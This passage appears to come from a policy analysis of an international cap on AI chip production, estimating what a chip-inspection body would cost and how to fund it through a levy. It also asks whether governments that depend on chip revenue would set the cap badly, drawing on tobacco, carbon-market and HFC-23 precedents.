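At $1.10 to the euro, the IAEA spends about $59,000 on verification per field inspection, and the OPCW spends about $174,000 per industry inspection, though the OPCW's verification budget also covers other work. *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, a Korea Times column by two former Australian nuclear officials, puts the number of IAEA inspectors at about 800, which is probably closer to the size of the whole safeguards department. Dividing the IAEA's verification spending by that number gives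 about $220,000 a person. The CTBTO needs few staff because its stations send data automatically and host countries run most of them, but building the network cost roughly $1 billion.

Suppose each employee of a chip inspectorate costs $250,000 a year, 20 inspectors work at each of 30 plants, and the 20.2 million existing chips sit in 2,000 data centres with about 10,000 chips each. Inspectors could visit each data centre four times a year at the IAEA's cost per inspection. Alternatively, the inspectorate could keep one person on duty at each data centre at all times, which would take five employees per data centre.

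| | Production cap only | Visits to data centres | Permanent presence in data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking new chips | $150 million | $150 million | $150 million |
| Monitoring data centres | – | $470 million | $2.5 billion |
| Finding undeclared plants and chips | $50 million | $150 million | $150 million |
| Research, laboratories and head office | $100 million | $230 million | $400 million |
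| **Total a year** | **$300 million** | **$1 billion** | **$3.2 billion** |
| Per chip, over 3 million chips | $100 | $333 | $1,067 |
| Share of a $70,000 price | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.5% |

The site numbers are invented, and the costs of searching, research and head office are guesses. The number of data centres matters most. If each held 2,000 chips, there would be 10,000 data centres, and quarterly visits alone would cost about $2.3 billion.

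A billion dollars is twice the IAEA's regular budget, but it isn't extravagant. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission spends over $900 million a year overseeing fewer than 100 power reactors, along with other users of nuclear material.

The levy could easily pay for the verification body. In the middle estimate it collects $93 billion a year, so a $1 billion inspectorate would take about 1 percent. The most expensive version would be a serious burden only in the low estimate, where it would take 18 percent of the $18 billion collected.

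Governments could also afford to fund the body directly. If the United States and China together paid 45 percent of its budget, as they do at the IAEA, their bill would be $450 million, less than half a percent of Nvidia's revenue in one quarter. So the best argument for a levy is that its revenue might arrive more reliably than government contributions do.

### Governments that pay late

Deutsch (2026) reports in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* that the OPCW was missing a quarter of its budget in November 2026, largely because the United States had not paid in full. The OPCW's new head, Sabrina Dallafior, told staff that it would pause operations in December, and it may have to stop destroying banned munitions in Syria. Koblentz (2026) adds in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that Washington has halted funding for finding and destroying chemical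 weapons.

The OPCW (2025) aims to keep €8 million to €9 million in a working capital fund for such gaps, less than half of the roughly €21 million now missing. Late payment can also do lasting damage, because money that arrives too late to spend in its intended year counts as a "cash surplus", and members have to agree on a new use for it.

The IAEA's position is similar. The EU (2026) told the agency's budget committee in May that members still owed €124.2 million, nearly a third of what the agency had billed them for 2025. The EU's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reported that by June the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August, and that more than half its members had not paid that year's contributions. In 2023 its director general, Rafael Grossi, had also warned that he would soon be unable to pay salaries, according to World Nuclear News'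 *IAEA to run out of money within weeks, Grossi warns*.

The column in The Korea Times accuses the United States and China of "bullying behaviour". An IAEA member loses its vote only when it is more than two years in arrears, so a government can pay a year late without penalty.

Members owed the United Nations $760 million at the end of 2024, and $709 million of that was still unpaid eleven months later, according to Bernama, Malaysia's news agency. The UN cut its 2026 budget to $3.45 billion and abolished 2,900 posts (IISD, *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts*). In July, UN officials still warned that money could run out by the end of August (Louis, 2026, *UN risks going broke by August end*).

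One of the UN's own rules had made this worse by requiring the UN to return money it had never received. If members owed $100 but paid only $80, and the UN spent the $80, the rule treated the other $20 as unspent money that the UN had to return to members. The General Assembly overhauled the rule in June 2026, according to UN News' *UN scraps rule forcing it to repay money it never received* (2026).

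Being useful to a large payer doesn't protect an inspectorate from funding cuts. Washington has reportedly limited funding to two WMD verification agencies, even though the State Department credits both with advancing American security (Stricker 2026, *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies*). If a chip inspectorate with a $1 billion budget lost a quarter of it, as the OPCW has, the shortfall would equal the cost of 1,000 inspectors.

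### Living on fees

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency, gets about 95 percent of its income of nearly CHF 500 million a year from fees for handling international patent and trademark applications. It barely depends on governments' contributions and usually runs a surplus. The basic fee for an international patent application is CHF 1,330, which applicants usually pay through their national patent office. They pay because WIPO won't process the application otherwise.

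This makes WIPO hard to put under financial pressure. In 2012 members of the US Congress were furious that it had sent computers to North Korea and Iran, but the United States contributes only about CHF 1.1 million a year. A later American law withholds 15 percent of US contributions to UN agencies that fail to protect whistleblowers, which for WIPO would be about CHF 170,000. An inspectorate with that much financial independence could report an American or Chinese violation without risking its budget. It would also be harder to discipline if it were badly run.

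But fees can influence an agency's priorities. Developing countries long complained that WIPO favoured the companies that paid it. Argentina and Brazil led a campaign for reform in 2004, and in 2007 the members adopted 45 recommendations on taking development into account. In 2015 the United States objected to WIPO using patent applicants' fees to subsidise a small register of regional product names. It expected the fees to benefit the people who paid them, and the chip makers' governments would probably take the same view of a levy.

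Drug regulation is a closer parallel because the regulator examines the companies that pay it. Since 1992 drug makers' fees have helped fund reviews by the US Food and Drug Administration, which agreed to meet deadlines in return. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than others, though the agency disputed the data. Chip makers that paid for inspections would probably ask for deadlines too, since delayed shipments are expensive. Deadlines seem reasonable for clearing shipments but would be dangerous for closing investigations.

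### When the cap tightens

A fixed fee of $333 a chip would pay for the inspectorate only while the cap stayed at 3 million. The table uses the prices in the running example to show how much the fee would raise under other caps and what fee would keep the budget at $1 billion.

| Cap | Income from a $333 fee | Fee that raises $1 billion | Share of chip price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | $1.3 billion | $250 | 0.4% |
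| 3 million | $1 billion | $333 | 0.5% |
| 1 million | $333 million | $1,000 | 1.1% |
| 300,000 | $100 million | $3,333 | 3.4% |

With a fixed fee, the inspectorate would lose two-thirds of its income if frightened governments cut the cap to 1 million. That would be a bad time to lay off inspectors, because a tighter cap makes each illegal chip more profitable. The staff would also have an interest in chip sales, since raising the cap to 4 million would bring in another $333 million. They wouldn't set the cap, but governments would ask them whether it was safe to loosen it. (National treasuries that relied on the levy would face a stronger version of this temptation.)

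The better approach is to set the budget first and divide it by the number of chips. Congress funds the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission this way, setting its budget and having it recover nearly all of the money from the companies it regulates. When some reactors closed, the owners of the others faced higher fees, and in 2018 Congress limited the annual fee for operating reactors. Chip makers might lobby for a similar limit, but their case would be weak because even a $3,333 fee is small next to the scarcity rent on a $97,000 chip.

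If governments banned new chips altogether, a fee on production would raise no money, but inspectors would still have to monitor the chips already in data centres. An annual charge of $50 on each of the 20.2 million existing chips would raise about $1 billion. The charge would give owners a small reason not to declare their chips, but anyone willing to hide a chip worth tens of thousands of dollars probably has a stronger reason than avoiding $50 a year.

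If the inspectorate's budget were fixed, any surplus from the levy would go to the compensation fund, so the inspectorate would gain nothing from higher chip sales. But the governments that set the budget could keep it too small. From the 1980s the Geneva Group, an informal alliance of large Western contributors, pushed UN agencies to freeze their budgets, first in real terms and later in cash terms. The IAEA came to rely more on voluntary contributions, which let donors choose the programmes they pay for. For 2025, the IAEA planned €160.8 million of operational work that its regular budget did not fund, more than a third of the size of that budget.

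A levy would not prevent this. The treaty could instead tie the budget to inflation and the number of declared sites, and pay the inspectors before anyone else. Otherwise the states sharing the surplus, some of which would be under inspection themselves, would receive more money if the body hired fewer inspectors.

### If a payer stops paying

Collecting the levy at the factory would make the verification body more dependent on one payer than the IAEA is. TSMC makes nearly all advanced AI chips, so it would pay most of the levy, whereas the United States, the IAEA's largest contributor, supplies about a quarter of that agency's regular budget. Taiwan's government, perhaps under pressure from Washington, could stop most of the income with a single order.

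The inspectorate could reduce this risk by copying WIPO and giving payers something they need. It might register each chip only after receiving the fee, and members could ban unregistered chips from their data centres. A chip maker that stopped paying would then lose its customers. A government that let its companies install unregistered chips would be openly breaking the agreement, which is harder to excuse than a late payment, but these measures would not stop a government that was ready to leave.

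At the end of March 2026, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) was owed CHF 13.6 million in contributions and CHF 0.4 million for satellite filings, which operators use to claim orbits and radio frequencies. These figures don't show who pays more reliably, because contributions are a much larger part of the ITU's income. The ITU can cancel the filing of an operator that doesn't pay, whereas its main sanctions against a state are interest and the loss of voting rights.

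A reserve would keep the inspectorate running if its income fell or stopped. An extra $667 on each of 3 million chips, charged for one year only, would raise $2 billion. That could fund a $1 billion inspectorate for two years with no other income, or cover a missing quarter of its budget for eight. The OPCW's working capital fund would cover only about five weeks of the OPCW's own spending. The treaty would have to forbid members to claim the reserve back or count it against their next bill, since a government short of money would be tempted to do either.

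Assessed contributions could serve as a backstop if an earthquake closed TSMC's factories or demand for chips collapsed. They would be less useful in a political dispute, because a government that had blocked the levy would be unlikely to pay its assessment. Interest on late payments is a weak remedy, since ITU members still run up arrears even though the ITU charges 3 percent a year from the fourth month and 6 percent from the seventh. Having every member pay a year's backstop in advance would be safer.

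Even with a levy, governments would have to pay for the first few years, because the inspectorate would need trained staff and equipment before the first taxed chip left a factory. Scher and Thiergart also argue that work on several of the technical methods must start early. If that preparation cost $200 million a year for four years, the levy could repay the $800 million in its first year by adding $267 to the price of a permit or the tax on each chip.

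## Would governments that depend on the rent set the cap badly?

Every government that gets money from the levy has a reason to care how much the cap raises, and the cap that raises the most may not be the safest. Cigarette taxes create the same problem, since governments often justify them on health grounds and then come to rely on the revenue.

### The cap that raises the most money

In the running example, the total rent is the number of chips multiplied by the gap between price and cost. If Q is the number of chips in hundreds of thousands, the gap is (80 − Q) thousand dollars per chip, and the total rent is Q(80 − Q) hundred million dollars. At 1 million chips, Q is 10, the gap is $70,000, and the rent is $70 billion.

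| Cap | Rent per chip | Total rent a year |
|---|---|---|
| No new chips | – | $0 |
| 1 million | $70,000 | $70 billion |
| 2 million | $60,000 | $120 billion |
| 4 million | $40,000 | $160 billion |
| 6 million | $20,000 | $120 billion |
| 8 million | $0 | $0 |

The rent peaks at 4 million chips a year, the output a monopolist would choose, so a treasury that wants as much money as possible would set the cap there. If 6 million chips a year would be safe, the treasury gains $40 billion by cutting the cap to 4 million, and buyers lose 2 million chips that could have been made safely. If only 2 million would be safe, the treasury gains the same $40 billion by raising the cap to 4 million, twice the safe number.

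Where the peak falls depends on demand. If the real industry's demand had an elasticity of 1 at every price, as in the middle estimate, a tighter cap would always raise more money. Halving output would leave a total margin of $87.50 for every $100 of today's sales, and cutting it to a quarter would leave $93.75. But a complete halt would raise nothing, whatever the shape of demand.

Most governments would weigh the money against other things. Suppose a government counts each dollar of rent as worth $1.50, because rent is easier to collect than unpopular taxes, and counts everyone else's gains and losses at face value. Suppose also that each chip does the same amount of harm to the world. The right cap is then the one at which the last chip's value to its buyer exceeds its production cost by exactly the harm it does. In the running example, the government picks a cap halfway between the right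 one and 4 million.

| Harm from each chip | Right cap | Cap the government picks |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 6 million | 5 million |
| $40,000 | 4 million | 4 million |
| $50,000 | 3 million | 3.5 million |
| $70,000 | 1 million | 2.5 million |
| $80,000 | No new chips | 2 million |

The mistake is most serious when the right cap is very low. When 3 million chips are safe, the government allows 17 percent too many, but when 1 million are safe, it allows two and a half times as many as it should. It accepts a complete halt only once each chip does $120,000 of harm, although $80,000 would justify one. The first few chips sell for the highest prices, so they are the hardest to give up. Raising the cap by 100,000 chips brings in $1.9 billion when the cap is 3 million and $6.9 billion when it is 500,000.

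Payments to other states give them the same interest. A non-producing state that receives 2 percent of the rent gets $3 billion a year under a cap of 3 million chips and $1.4 billion under a cap of 1 million. It already had a reason to oppose the tighter cap, because its companies would pay more for chips, and now its treasury would lose money too. If the fund paid a hundred states, each would have a financial reason to vote against an emergency cut.

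How much a government minds losing the money depends on its other income. The US government collects more than $5 trillion a year, so even the whole $150 billion would add only about 3 percent. Taiwan's central government spends roughly $100 billion a year. If it received $15 billion from the fund, a sudden cut would be very painful.

### American states and tobacco companies

In 1998 the four largest American cigarette makers settled lawsuits that 46 states had brought to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. The companies agreed to pay the states every year indefinitely, in amounts that depend largely on how many cigarettes the companies ship. Haile (2009), in *Sin Taxes*, argues that such money creates a conflict of interest, because a state that protects its citizens' health loses revenue. In 2008 the states received $8.2 billion from the settlement and another $15.6 billion from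 tobacco taxes.

In 2003, five years after settling with Philip Morris, many of the states took its side in court. The company had lost a $10.1 billion case over "light" cigarettes in Illinois, and the judge required a $12 billion bond before it could appeal. Philip Morris warned that it might then miss its next payment to the states, about $2.5 billion. According to the Los Angeles Times' *37 Attorneys General Back Philip Morris*, the attorneys general of 37 states asked the judge to reduce the bond, and California alone stood to lose $330.7 million. Christine Gregoire, who had helped negotiate the settlement, denied that she was bailing out the industry. In a statement from the Washington State Office of the Attorney General, she argued that taxpayers would otherwise have to pay for the harm from smoking. She had a point, but the states now needed the company to stay in business. The judge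 reduced the bond, and CBS News reported that the states were pleased.

Many states also borrowed against their future payments. Johnson, Kioko and Abbas (2013) found in *Tobacco Securitization & Public Spending* that 18 states and the District of Columbia had sold over $47 billion of bonds, mostly to reduce budget deficits. The average state spent $13 million a year on discouraging smoking, and states that borrowed spent about $6 million a year less. But the difference was not statistically significant when measured per resident, so this is fairly weak evidence that borrowing changed policy.

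Borrowing could reduce the conflict, because a state that has sold its tobacco payments to investors loses nothing when people stop smoking. But states ended up bearing some of the risk that investors were supposed to take on. ProPublica's *How Wall Street Tobacco Deals Left States With Billions in Toxic Debt* reports that New Jersey gave up $406 million of its remaining tobacco money in 2014 to rescue two of its bonds. Creditors might likewise press a state that borrowed against its share of a chip levy to keep the cap loose.

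Even so, the states did not protect cigarette sales. ProPublica reports that smoking bans and tax rises made sales fall nearly twice as fast as the bonds' forecasters expected. Shipments fell 62 percent, from about 442 billion cigarettes in 1999 to 166 billion in 2024, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Up in Smoke*.

One reason is that a higher cigarette tax usually raises more money even though people smoke less, so the same policy served both health and revenue. A chip treasury would likewise gain revenue from tightening the cap if the cap were above 4 million chips. New Jersey seems to have passed the revenue peak in 2007, when it raised its cigarette tax by 17.5 cents a pack and, according to Haile, lost $22 million in revenue. The tobacco settlement increases payments by at least 3 percent a year for inflation, so the states' income from it stays roughly level if shipments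 fall by 3 percent a year. *States' Addiction to Sins* (Dadayan 2019) notes that taxes of this kind play a rather small role in state budgets.

### A government that sells the cigarettes

China's government is much closer to the tobacco industry. The same agency regulates tobacco and runs China Tobacco, which has 96 percent of the country's cigarette market. The Examination's *China Tobacco by the Numbers* puts the company's taxes and profit payments to the central government at $213 billion in 2022, almost as much as the official defence budget. Wang (2026) reports in *SOEs to share more after-tax profits with govt* that the company hands over 35 percent of its after-tax profits, the highest rate for any state industry. According to NDTV, cigarette consumption rose by 39 percent in China between 2003 and 2023, while sales fell by 26 percent in the rest of the world.

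The need for revenue can't fully explain this. Chinese incomes grew quickly over those years, which made cigarettes easier to afford, and the treasury would probably gain from a higher tax. Caixin's *China Urged to Raise Tobacco Taxes as Health Costs Outpace Industry Revenue* (2026) reports that when China raised its tobacco tax in May 2015, wholesale sales fell by 15.9 percent in the first month compared with a year earlier, but revenue from the wholesale tax rose by 4 billion yuan. It also cites an estimate that smoking costs the country 1.6 times what the industry brings in. The agency that sells cigarettes has more to lose from lower sales than the treasury does, and it helps make the policy.

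Some producing states could face a similar conflict even without a levy. Taiwan's government owns about 6 percent of TSMC, so it already earns more when the company sells more chips.

### Carbon auctions

Ten north-eastern American states run a carbon market called the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI). They auction allowances to power companies and are supposed to spend the proceeds on energy efficiency and similar projects.

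Several states used the money to cover budget shortfalls instead. KUER (2010) reported that New York had taken $90 million, New Jersey about $65 million and New Hampshire about $3 million. A New York official said the state had been "running out of money". New York took another $41 million in 2015, according to Columbia Law School, and Connecticut took $3.3 million in 2016.

But the states diverted the money without loosening the cap. Connecticut Public (2017) reported that the region's power-sector emissions had nearly halved since the market began. The cap covers the whole region, so a state that wanted to sell more allowances would have had to persuade the others. It also had little to gain, since New York's $90 million covered about 1 percent of a $9.2 billion deficit. Governments would find the rent from a chip cap far more tempting.

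### Paying factories to destroy a gas

Carbon credits for destroying HFC-23, a by-product of making refrigerant, were worth enough to change what factories produced. A factory earned 11,700 credits for each tonne it destroyed. At $10 a credit, a factory that made 1,000 tonnes of refrigerant and 30 tonnes of HFC-23 would earn $3.5 million by destroying the gas, or about $3,500 for each tonne of refrigerant. Öko-Institut (2005), a German research institute, warned that the credits could be worth more than the refrigerant cost to make, and that companies might build factories just to earn them.

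By 2012, 19 factories had received 46 percent of all the credits issued, according to IGSD's *Profits on Carbon Credits Drive Output of a Harmful Gas*, a reprint of a New York Times report. In the first few years, more than half of them ran only until they had made the most gas they could claim credits for, then shut until the next year. Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, found that factories produced significantly less HFC-23 when they could not earn credits.

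The scheme may have done less harm than this suggests. Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016), in *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects*, compared the undeserved credits with emission cuts that earned no credits, and concluded that the two probably cancelled out. The rules limited credits to a factory's past output and excluded new factories. But the result depends on how much gas the factories would have released without the scheme, which nobody knows. In the case Munnings and colleagues consider most realistic, the net effect could range from 118 million extra tonnes of carbon dioxide to 503 million fewer.

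Governments that received part of the income fought to keep it. China taxed the credits at 65 percent and claimed to hold about $700 million, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Subsidies for super greenhouse gas manufacture must be eliminated*. China and India, which both had representatives on the UN board that awarded the credits, resisted reform. The board's former chairman, Martin Hession, said even suggesting lower payments was "politically hard". Some Chinese producers threatened to release the gas if the payments stopped.

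For new contracts, the board eventually cut the amount of gas that could earn credits from 3 percent to 1 percent of refrigerant output, and the European Union banned the credits from its carbon market in 2013. A government's share does not fully explain how hard it fought. A former American environmental official thought China was more willing than India to consider changes, partly because China was developing newer refrigerants.

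A chip fund could make the same mistake if it paid states to destroy old chips. Whenever the payment exceeded the cost of making a chip, someone would have a reason to make chips just to destroy them.

### Governments that gave up the money

The United States once gave up a much more important source of revenue. Before the First World War, duties on drink and tobacco supplied more than a third of government revenue in both Britain and the United States, according to Snowdon's *The Wages of Sin Taxes*. Prohibition banned the sale of alcohol in 1920, and the federal government lost most of its revenue from drink. It could afford the loss because Congress had introduced an income tax in 1913 and raised it steeply during the war. But income tax receipts fell by more than half in the Depression, and the country repealed Prohibition in 1933. Donald Boudreaux and A. C. Pritchard argued in 1994 that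 the government's need for money was a major reason for repeal.

British India's opium trade is closer to a chip cap, because the government auctioned a limited quantity for export. In 1907 it agreed to cut exports to China by a tenth of their original level each year if China suppressed its own opium farming, and in 1913 it stopped selling opium for the Chinese market. Opium's share of Indian revenue had been shrinking for decades, and auction prices rose sharply as exports fell, which softened the loss of revenue.

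Both governments had other income when they acted. Congress could also let revenue from the CFC tax dwindle, since it was a tiny part of the federal budget. A state that used chip revenue to fund its schools or pensions would find a halt much harder to accept.

### Ways to weaken the temptation

A body that receives none of the money could set the cap, much as central banks set interest rates in many countries. Its members could serve long fixed terms on fixed salaries. But governments would still appoint them, and could ignore the body or leave the treaty if it cut the cap too far. The body would also need honest advice from the inspectors, whose budget should not depend on chip sales.

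The fund could pay governments a fixed amount each year and save the rest. If it paid out $100 billion a year, it would save $50 billion a year with the cap at 3 million chips. Governments could then tighten the cap to 2 million chips without reducing the payout, because the rent would still be $120 billion. At 1 million chips the rent would be $70 billion, and four years of savings would cover the gap for nearly seven years. In a complete halt, those savings would last only two years. Governments short of money would be tempted to spend the savings early, as New York did with its carbon revenue.

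Norway saves its oil revenue and aims to spend only the expected return on its fund, about 3 percent a year. If a chip fund saved $150 billion a year for ten years, it could then pay out $45 billion a year even after a halt. But it would have almost nothing to pay states in the first few years, when they would be deciding whether to join.

Equal dividends to citizens would keep the money out of government budgets. $150 billion shared among 8.2 billion people comes to about $18 each. A cut from 3 million chips to 1 million would cost each person about $10 a year, and few people would campaign against that. National dividends could be larger, though, and voters might defend them fiercely. After Governor Bill Walker halved the yearly dividend that Alaska pays residents from its oil fund in 2016, Mike Dunleavy won the next election after promising to restore it in full. Dividends would also leave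 no money for inspections or for states that have to be paid to comply.

Governments could also set the rate so that a looser cap brings in no extra money, which would leave the treasury no reason to prefer one. To raise $100 billion, they would charge $25,000 a chip under a cap of 4 million and $50,000 under a cap of 2 million. But permit holders would keep the rest of the rent, which is $60 billion at 4 million chips and $20 billion at 2 million, so chip makers would lobby for the looser cap. Below about 1.55 million chips, the whole rent is less than $100 billion, so no rate could raise that much.

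A planned end date would encourage governments to prepare to do without the money, but they might not keep to that date. In 1936 Pennsylvania introduced a temporary 10 percent tax on alcohol to help the city of Johnstown recover from a flood. The state still collects the tax, now at 18 percent. If governments did expect the money to stop on the planned date, they would have a reason to earn as much as possible before then, and states that obeyed the cap only because of the payments might leave the treaty afterwards.

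An independent body and a fixed payout would probably work best together, because governments would interfere less with the body's decisions as long as their payments were safe. Even together, they would have trouble lasting through a long halt.

### Would recipients defend the cap?

Some dependence might help, because states that earn money from the cap have a reason to keep it. The state that gets 2 percent of the rent receives $3 billion if the cap is 3 million chips and nothing if it is 8 million, which is too high to have any effect. It would probably resist pressure from its own chip buyers to abolish the cap, much as China and India resisted attempts to end the HFC-23 credits.

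New Jersey shows that the money has to be large enough to keep a government in the scheme. Governor Chris Christie used about $65 million of carbon revenue to help balance the 2010 budget and announced the next year that he would take the state out of RGGI, according to Inside Climate News' *Call for NJ Governor to Repay $65 Million to Carbon Fund*. The nine other states stayed, and New Jersey has since rejoined. Members invested $856 million from the scheme in 2024, according to RGGI, Inc.'s *RGGI Proceeds Report 2024* (2026).

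Governments that receive the rent would defend having a cap, but not necessarily at the right level. The state with a 2 percent share would get $3.2 billion at 4 million chips, so it would oppose abolishing a cap of 3 million but push to loosen it. If more than 4 million chips a year were safe, the state's influence would at worst make chips scarcer than necessary. If only a few hundred thousand were safe, its influence would help keep a cap in place but make the cap much harder to tighten. People who think the world may need a complete halt should therefore want governments to pay for it out of savings or ordinary taxes.
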